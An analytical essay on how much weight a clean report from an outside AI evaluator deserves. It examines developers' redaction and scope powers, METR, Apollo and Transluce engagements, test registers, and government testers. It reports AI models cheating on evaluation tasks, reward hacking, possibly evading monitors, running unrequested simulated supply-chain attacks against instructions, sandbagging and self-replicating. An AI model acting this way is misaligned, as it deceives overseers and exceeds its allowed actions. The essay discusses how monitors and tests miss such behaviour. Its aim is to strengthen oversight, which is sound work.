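Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model behaves dangerously in one of two settings, when customers use it or when the developer's own staff do, and considers the two equally likely. The evaluator is allowed to examine only customers' use, where it would find 90% of dangers. Its search power for the whole model is then 45%, and a fully reported null lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 19%. Nearly all of the remaining risk is in staff use, which the evaluator never examined. The probability of danger there has risen from 15% to 17%, while in customers' use it has fallen from 15% to 2%.

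A reader who doesn't know about the limit on the test's scope will assume the evaluator covered both settings and will put the probability of danger at 4%. The evaluator can prevent this mistake only if it is free to say what it did not examine.

A developer that already suspects where a problem lies can choose the scope to avoid it. If only one in five possible dangers falls inside the scope, search power drops to 18% and a finding of nothing leaves the probability of a problem at 26%, even if nobody cuts anything from the report. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the choice was deliberate, because every test leaves something out, usually for a practical reason.

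### Marked and unmarked cuts

A developer's power over a report can range from a right to comment to a right to approve the whole text. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran after a model's release, but that results from red teaming before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed the company's approval. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report went into a system card.

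A developer's right to redact a report weakens a null less if the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of dangers, and the developer removes 40% of those findings because they rest on confidential information. If nobody marks the gaps, r is 0.6 and a clean report lowers the probability of danger from the usual prior of 30% to 16%. If the evaluator always says when the developer has cut something important, a clean report without such a note lowers it to 4%, the same as if the developer couldn't cut anything.

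The note then becomes a warning, but a weaker one the more common such notes are. If developers also cut something important, for innocent reasons, from 5% of the reports in which the evaluator found nothing, a note raises the probability of danger to 76%. If they do so in half of those reports, a note leaves the probability at 26%, and readers learn almost nothing from it. Evaluators therefore need a strict rule for when to add a note.

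### METR's three engagements in 2026

METR worked under three different sets of terms within about four months, and described each of them publicly.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust.

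The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But any company could leave silently until it had approved the release of some of its confidential information. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

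METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which makes it harder to judge any one of them. If a report attributes poor monitoring to one of four unnamed companies, a reader who knows nothing else about them can only assign each a 25% chance of being the one. Most of the blame then falls on the three companies that weren't at fault.

In June METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that those staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

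OpenAI did let METR publish unflattering results. METR reported that the model had cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still doubted that the model could fully automate AI research, but because its own test gave no clear answer, it had to rely partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share.

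METR thought the model's misbehaviour was partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably have caught something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. An evaluator can't tell a well-behaved model from an evasive one through ordinary testing before release. METR argues that telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so a finding of nothing from a test without such access may become weaker evidence as models improve.

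Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of the third engagement, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July 2026. Earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

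OpenAI first planned to have the three researchers on its premises for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a more complete set of records. If six days would give a search power of 90%, two days would give 54% on the exponential curve, and finding nothing would leave a 17% probability of danger instead of 4%. This comparison probably understates the value of the later visits, because more time with the first set of records could not have revealed what was missing from it.

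OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report by Wijk and colleagues contained more than a hundred passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

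They admit that thinking about future invitations affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, because they knew it might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | The developer's power over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and confidential information from four developers | Could redact or leave silently, but not approve the text |
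| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | One model and selected information from OpenAI | Had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Records from dates that OpenAI set | Could redact non-public information |

The admission about invitations should lower an outsider's estimate of r a little, though how much is hard to say. If such concerns led an evaluator to soften one in ten serious findings so much that readers missed them, the probability of danger after a strong search reported nothing would be 8% instead of 4%. METR may not have softened any finding that much. The estimate of r should be lower still for an evaluator that has the same concerns and doesn't mention them, but readers can't tell when this is the case.

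### What the companies promised and what they asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

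In their letter on embedded evaluators, which had more than 200 signatures by October, researchers ask for control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The voluntary pledge that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September requires outside evaluation but does not explain how it should work, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

Two people familiar with those talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One of the two said the proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators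 had moved on.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text, but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

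Anthropic's distinction has a practical reason, since a new evaluator is more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But a new evaluator also has the most to gain from pleasing the company, because its first reports may determine whether it gets more freedom. Outsiders know least about how such an evaluator works, so an approval right weakens trust in its null results the most. Anthropic was still working out how its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, would report its findings. METR, which had worked with Anthropic before, received its employee-like access later in October.

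### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on quite different terms.

| Assessor | Length | What it may examine | Contact with OpenAI's staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Four claims about whether models work against their developers, for agreed models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redaction |
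| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Not reported | One large training run | Not reported | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Not reported | The internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Findings as the work proceeds |

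Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether training rewards models for subverting the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether someone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

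The same rule applies to Apollo's reports. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion but may not object to the conclusion for being unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. As written, these rights protect r fairly well. A reader may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, so trust in Apollo matters more than it would with a full report.

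METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample saved versions of the model from this run, its outputs and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR said in its October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

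Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It may ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can therefore see some of the limits on the study, which they couldn't if the developer refused requests in private.

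Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. It will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds nothing wrong with an internal-only model, a committee that started with a 30% probability of danger can lower it to 4%, assuming a search power of 90%. The public learns nothing, so it should stay at 30%. If Transluce does find something wrong, the public will hear about it only if someone else discloses it. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives do not settle, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly.

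### Conversations with employees

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of ten internal systems contains a danger. The evaluator has time to examine three systems and finds 90% of dangers in the systems it examines. If it chooses all three at random, it has a 27% chance of finding a danger that exists, and finding nothing lowers the probability of danger to 24%. If an employee suggests one system and is right 60% of the time, and the evaluator chooses the other two at random, the chance of finding the danger rises to 62%, and finding nothing lowers the probability of danger to 14%.

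Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio republished. Under this rule, an employee can't quietly point out a problem, and may be particularly reluctant to speak after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

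Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a reason to want this rule, because an employee can be wrong or describe an old version of a system. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then see the gap, but they may not be able to tell whether OpenAI refused to confirm a false rumour or to admit a real problem.

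### Trade secrets and the price of access

Developers have good reasons to want some control over these reports. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and an evaluator who sees several companies' methods could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Technology companies commonly forbid their contractors to publish confidential information, and METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. OpenAI has ways to protect secrets other than cutting text, since its protocols include cooling-off and responsible disclosure periods.

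A redaction right can make a null result more informative if it persuades the developer to give the evaluator more access. Suppose that without a redaction right, the evaluator gets only limited access, with s = 0.5 and r = 1. A null result then lowers the 30% prior to 18%. If accepting a redaction right gets the evaluator much deeper access, with s = 0.9 and r = 0.8, a null result lowers the prior to 11%. With s at 0.9, the null result is more informative than it would be without the redaction right as long as r stays above 0.56.

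Critics reply that the outsider can't measure r, while the developer can change it after seeing the findings. Secrets can also matter to safety. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. A company's training method could be both the reason a model hides its reasoning and the secret a rival most wants. A rule that protects every secret would then remove the finding, even if everyone applied it in good faith.

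Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four assessors reported finding nothing, the public would not know whether the company had kept its commitments.

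Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It describes the agreements as a first phase. Its planned second assessment with Transluce would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would provide some of what critics say is missing.

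By December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the test's narrow scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. If they are right, Apollo should report that the evidence was insufficient, which its agreement appears to allow. A headline that Apollo "found no subversion" would be accurate but would imply far more than the test could support.

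### When silence is bad news

A developer that cannot change a report may still be able to stop its publication. If it does, only people who know about the test will notice that no report came out.

The economist Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in "Good News and Bad News" (1981). In his model, a seller knows the quality of his product and can prove it. He may withhold this information but can't lie about it. Milgrom showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, the seller discloses everything, because buyers interpret silence as the worst possible news.

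Suppose five developers each have a test report that shows how likely their model is to cause serious harm, with figures of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If none of them publishes, readers assume each model is at the average, 30%. The two developers with lower figures then gain by publishing. The remaining three average 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes as well. That leaves an average of 45%, so the developer at 40% publishes too. Readers can then work out that the last figure is 50% without seeing the report.

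This reasoning only works if readers know that all five developers have a report. In "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985), the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that a manager can get away with withholding bad news when investors aren't sure he has any news. AI developers have often been in this position, because outsiders did not know which evaluators had tested which models.

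If a test finds 90% of dangers and the prior probability of danger is 30%, a published null lowers that probability to 4%, even when developers publish every null and suppress every finding. The result is the same as when r is 1. Under the same policy, the probability of danger after silence depends on the share of models tested. If that share is a, a dangerous model has no report with probability 1 − a + 0.9a, where 0.9a is the chance of a suppressed finding, and a safe model has no report with probability 1 − a.

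| Share of models tested | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

When testing is rare, a developer can hide a bad result without raising much suspicion, because its silence looks like that of the many companies that never ordered a test. If nine in ten models are tested, silence becomes strong evidence of danger. A developer that didn't test its model then comes under suspicion too, which gives it a reason to start testing.

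Readers may not be suspicious enough of a missing report for this to work. "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. Players who received no information did not lower their estimates enough, and players with bad news exploited this by withholding it. Journalists and regulators may do better, but they first have to notice that a report is missing.

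Because METR's pilot offered companies a silent exit, a reader who sees four developers in the report can't tell whether a fifth took part and left after METR found something worrying. There is no evidence that this happened, but METR could have ruled it out for every reader by naming the participants before the pilot began. METR says that its working relationships influenced the decision to offer the silent exit. Without that offer, some companies might have refused to join, and the pilot would have revealed less about the companies that stayed.

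### A public register of tests

A register would list each test when it begins. Each entry would need to name the model, or give a code name, along with the evaluator, the question, and the date by which a result is due. An outsider who saw no published result could then check whether the model had been tested. If nobody had tested it, his estimate would stay at 30%. If an evaluator had tested it and published nothing by the due date, he would become almost certain that the evaluator had found something.

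Some reports would go missing for innocent reasons, such as illness or a long argument about a trade secret. Suppose this happens to one in ten tests that find nothing. If a registered test had no report, the probability of danger would then be 80%. Without a register, and with half of all models tested, the lack of a report would put it at 43%. Suppressing a report would therefore hurt the developer much more with a register, even though the register gives nobody the right to publish anything.

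Parts of such a register already exist. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests by model, including a saved version of Claude Opus 4.6 for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Without that entry, an outsider might not have known that Apollo had looked at the model, or might have taken its silence to mean that it found nothing. A list that an evaluator compiles after testing is less useful than one started beforehand, because an agreement may bar the evaluator from mentioning a test that went badly.

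OpenAI's November agreements come closer to a true register. The public knows who all four assessors are before any has reported, and that Transluce's six weeks should end in January 2027. If Transluce hasn't reported by the end of spring, readers can ask why. The agreements reveal less about when to expect findings from METR and Goodfire, so a missing report from either would be harder to notice.

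A register could also discourage testing. A developer that suspects a problem may not hire an evaluator if it can't hide the result. A model with no entry would then deserve some suspicion, but less than one whose entry has no report, so the developer would still benefit from avoiding the test. Requiring a test of every frontier model would remove that option. Developers would also object that entries reveal unreleased products. The register could keep an entry sealed until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever came first, as long as the developer could not delete it.

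In medicine, such a list has revealed how many antidepressant trials went unpublished. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register trials they intend to use for a drug's approval. "Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compares the FDA's files on 74 trials with what journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published.

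Turner and colleagues judged that another 11 of the 36 were published in a way that made the result look positive. A list of tests would not have exposed these, because all 11 had been published. They could detect them only because the FDA also held the original results. The unredacted report that Transluce will give to the OpenAI committee could allow a similar check, but the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has not publicly promised to correct a misleading version.

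## Government testers

A government tester avoids much of the pressure that commercial evaluators face, because it does not need the developer to pay it or hire it again. AISI can report a flaw in an OpenAI model without losing a fee, and OpenAI cannot replace AISI with a more lenient competitor.

Government testers still face other pressures. British and American testers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The politicians who set their budgets and choose their leaders usually want the AI industry to grow. Many of the staff have worked for developers or could later. Secrecy rules can also let a government withhold a finding without giving a reason.

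### Powers, money and publication in late 2026

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, but it cannot compel a developer to take part. In 10 Downing Street's December 2026 statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. A month later, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety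 are reporting to the White House* found in November that CAISI still was not publishing and had no permanent head. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

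| Body | Legal power to test | Access | Budget | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | By consent, often before release | About $80–90 million a year | Publishes findings on named models, without sensitive details |
| US CAISI | None | By consent, sometimes in classified settings | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Stopped in June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Can demand it | Part of the Commission's budget | Article 92 does not require it |

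The figure for Britain's AISI comes from two comparisons with CAISI. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes part of a loan in CAISI's funding, which brings it to about $15 million this year. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

The AI Office's power matters most when a developer would otherwise refuse a test, but a legal order does not guarantee that the test will be thorough. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early account that testers need regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best, as well as a version trained without safeguards. A developer that hands over a model under threat of a fine may be much less helpful in those discussions. The AI Act is also limited to models that a developer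 puts on the EU market, so it largely does not cover a model that a company uses only among its own staff in California.

### Developers, ministers and careers

A developer could punish AISI for a harsh report by withholding its next model. OpenAI did not do this in 2026. AISI published damaging findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, and by early December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber safeguards in the public version. This is good evidence that a government tester can keep its access after a bad report, although it comes from only one developer, which politicians were watching closely at the time. Access can also be incomplete, as when AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

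AISI's access has diplomatic value too. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. A British minister might therefore want to stay on good terms with a developer even if AISI's testers did not care.

Developers can also influence a public tester's budget. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a capable tester, but also prefer a civilian body it knows to security officials who could delay a release. If a tester's most useful political ally is a company it tests, the tester has some reason to avoid upsetting that company, even without a contract between them. CAISI needs allies, because it received the same $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director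 tells lawmakers*.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in the private sector. A tester who expects to apply to a developer in two years may not want to embarrass it. But finding a serious flaw is also a good way to show skill, and a developer that wants good red teamers might hire the tester who found it. The search would probably be much weaker without people who have built frontier models. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI.

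Past employment can also matter politically. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. CAISI's staff might therefore hesitate to clear an Anthropic model, which would make a finding of nothing about one more believable than usual. They might also hesitate to criticise a company that the White House likes.

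In Britain, political pressure currently favours warnings. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI safety, asked AISI to publish the letter, and his office released it the next day. While this pressure lasts, a finding of nothing from AISI probably deserves slightly more weight, and a warning slightly less. A later prime minister who mainly wants investment from AI companies might not ask AISI to publish such a letter.

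### How hard AISI searches

The AI Security Institute's record on safeguards is good evidence of its testers' effort. The institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

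AISI searched long enough to find the second model's jailbreak, but a team that gave both models the same short test could easily have reported finding nothing in the second. Suppose the first jailbreak took ten minutes to find on average and the second took 40 times as long. On the exponential curve, an hour's search would find the first almost every time but the second only 14% of the time. The team would need about 15 hours for a 90% chance of finding the second.

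AISI is also willing to publish bad news about a leading model. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on. The attacks were all simulated, and the model's cyber classifiers were switched off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope.

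This openness is fairly recent in one respect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents general trends and deliberately avoids comparing particular models or developers, so readers learn that safeguards vary a great deal but not which company has the weak ones.

### When AISI finds nothing

AISI found no attacks by GPT-5.5 and published that result itself. The published percentages for the other two models are consistent with 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, which is only a guess, finding no attacks would show with 95% confidence that the model's attack rate in this test was below about 6%. A model that attacked once in 100 runs on average would still have a 62% chance of making no attacks in 48 runs.

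AISI named two limits that more runs would not remove. A model may behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are simulated. AISI also used information from earlier incidents to assess the models, but a full assessment would have to find new kinds of failure too. It called this an "urgent and open technical question". The null result for GPT-5.5 therefore covers one known kind of misbehaviour and is little evidence about others.

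AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains a broader null, that there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. AISI also found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, and that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The null therefore covers only what models tried to do without instructions, and doesn't show that they lacked the ability.

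The report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate their capabilities. The problem is worse for sandbagging, because a model that is good at it would look like a model that could not do the task. Tests are therefore least likely to detect sandbagging in the models that would be most worrying. AISI's success with jailbreaks is only weak evidence that it could detect sandbagging, since a jailbreak is obvious once it works.

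AISI's early procedure could also miss dangers by stopping too soon. It began with automated tests that took a few days, and brought in human experts only if those tests gave a worrying or surprising result. Suppose the automated tests flag 60% of dangers and the experts confirm 90% of those. The procedure then has a search power of 54%, and a null lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 16%. More expert time cannot raise search power above 60%, because the experts never see the dangers that the automated tests miss. AISI listed such false negatives as an open question. It also wrote its plans and draft reports before it received a model. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results, but outsiders can check for such changes only if AISI publishes the plan.

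A finding that AI lacks a capability can become outdated within months. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that such tests show a model's minimum capabilities. Sol's failures showed how one model performed under one set of test conditions and did not establish a limit on what AI could do.

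### Chinese and American models

CAISI's mission gives it a reason to prefer some findings to others. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that CAISI would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure US dominance of international AI standards. *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (Investing News Network) reports that CAISI must also look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' systems. Finding a flaw in a Chinese model supports this mission, while finding a serious flaw in an American one could help a foreign government argue for the regulation CAISI is meant to guard against.

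In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models complied with 8%. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

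The same month, the American developer OpenAI itself disclosed in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, and discovered otherwise only after further analysis. If it had stopped at its first conclusion, it might have reported that it found nothing serious. OpenAI presented the work with CAISI as a successful collaboration that had made its product more secure.

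These cases do not show that CAISI favors American companies. It found serious flaws in an American product and kept working on them when it could have stopped. The difference between 94% and 8% is also too large to attribute to national bias, since CAISI applied the same test to both countries' models. The difference in publicity need not reflect bias either. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and publish what they find, whereas CAISI saw an early version of ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement, and OpenAI needed time to fix the flaws.

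The cases show that bad results for Chinese models could reach the public more easily than bad results for American ones. Suppose that CAISI finds 80% of dangers in any model, but that 90% of its findings about Chinese models become public and only 50% of those about American models do. A published null would lower the probability of danger from 30% to 11% for a Chinese model, and to 20% for an American one. Nobody outside government can estimate the real percentages, because CAISI announced more than 40 evaluations without listing them.

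Since June, even these differences matter less. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, found something that stayed secret, or lacked the staff to look as hard. As long as it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

### Models that favour the government

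A government tester may have no reason to look for some dangers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, are concerned about secret loyalties, in which a developer has trained a model to advance one actor's interests whenever it can. The US executive branch has good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or China, but much less reason to check whether the model favours the president or his officials.

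Their argument also depends on the executive's power over developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that wanted contracts or quick approvals might build a model loyal to the government without being asked. Congressional staff use many of the same models to prepare research and draft memos, so even a slight bias could affect the people who are supposed to check the executive.

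If the only authorised testers never look for a loyalty to their own government, their search power for it is zero, and a clean report should not change the reader's estimate of how likely that loyalty is. This holds even if the danger is unlikely. Dillingham and colleagues do not show that any developer has built a model with such a loyalty, and officials within the executive branch have different interests. A general would not want software that put one official's interests ahead of accurate intelligence, and a new president would have strong reason to look for loyalties to the last one.

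CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but it had no equivalent test for the American government's narratives. This omission was sensible in a report on Chinese AI, but it would be a problem in a general test of political neutrality. The same concern applies to AISI, which British ministers oversee, and to the AI Office, which the European Commission runs.

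### Congress, foreign testers and a duty to publish

Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, with legal authority to test the models that government uses. Opposition members would have a strong reason to want the models searched for loyalties to the president, but they might have little influence over the search when the president's party controls Congress. Congress could also close the team by ending its funding, as it did with the original office in 1995. The team would also need deep access to the models. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, auditors uncovered a hidden objective only when they had the model's weights and training data.

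Oversight by bodies without a technical team has achieved less. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and CAISI had not resumed by November. A bill would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, which would make it harder to abolish but leave it in the executive branch. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary inquiry has recommended a standing committee on AI. The committee could demand reports but would depend on others for testing.

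Testers from another country have a different national interest. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an American model secretly favours the US government. If American testers never look for this loyalty and report nothing, the chance stays at 5%. If British testers would find and report such a loyalty half the time, their reporting nothing lowers the chance to 2.6%. But the British testers would need the American company's consent to look closely, and their own government might not want to publish an accusation against an ally.

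Governments have made more progress on shared testing methods than on joint conclusions about models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. Its first guidance, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers topics such as choosing tests and drawing out a model's full abilities. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they can cause every member to miss the same problems.

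The Australian inquiry suggested that developers who train models abroad could meet its proposed evaluation requirements through the network's institutes. This would save work, and a small country could benefit from a test it could not run itself. But ten governments that rely on the same AISI test would have the results of only one search.

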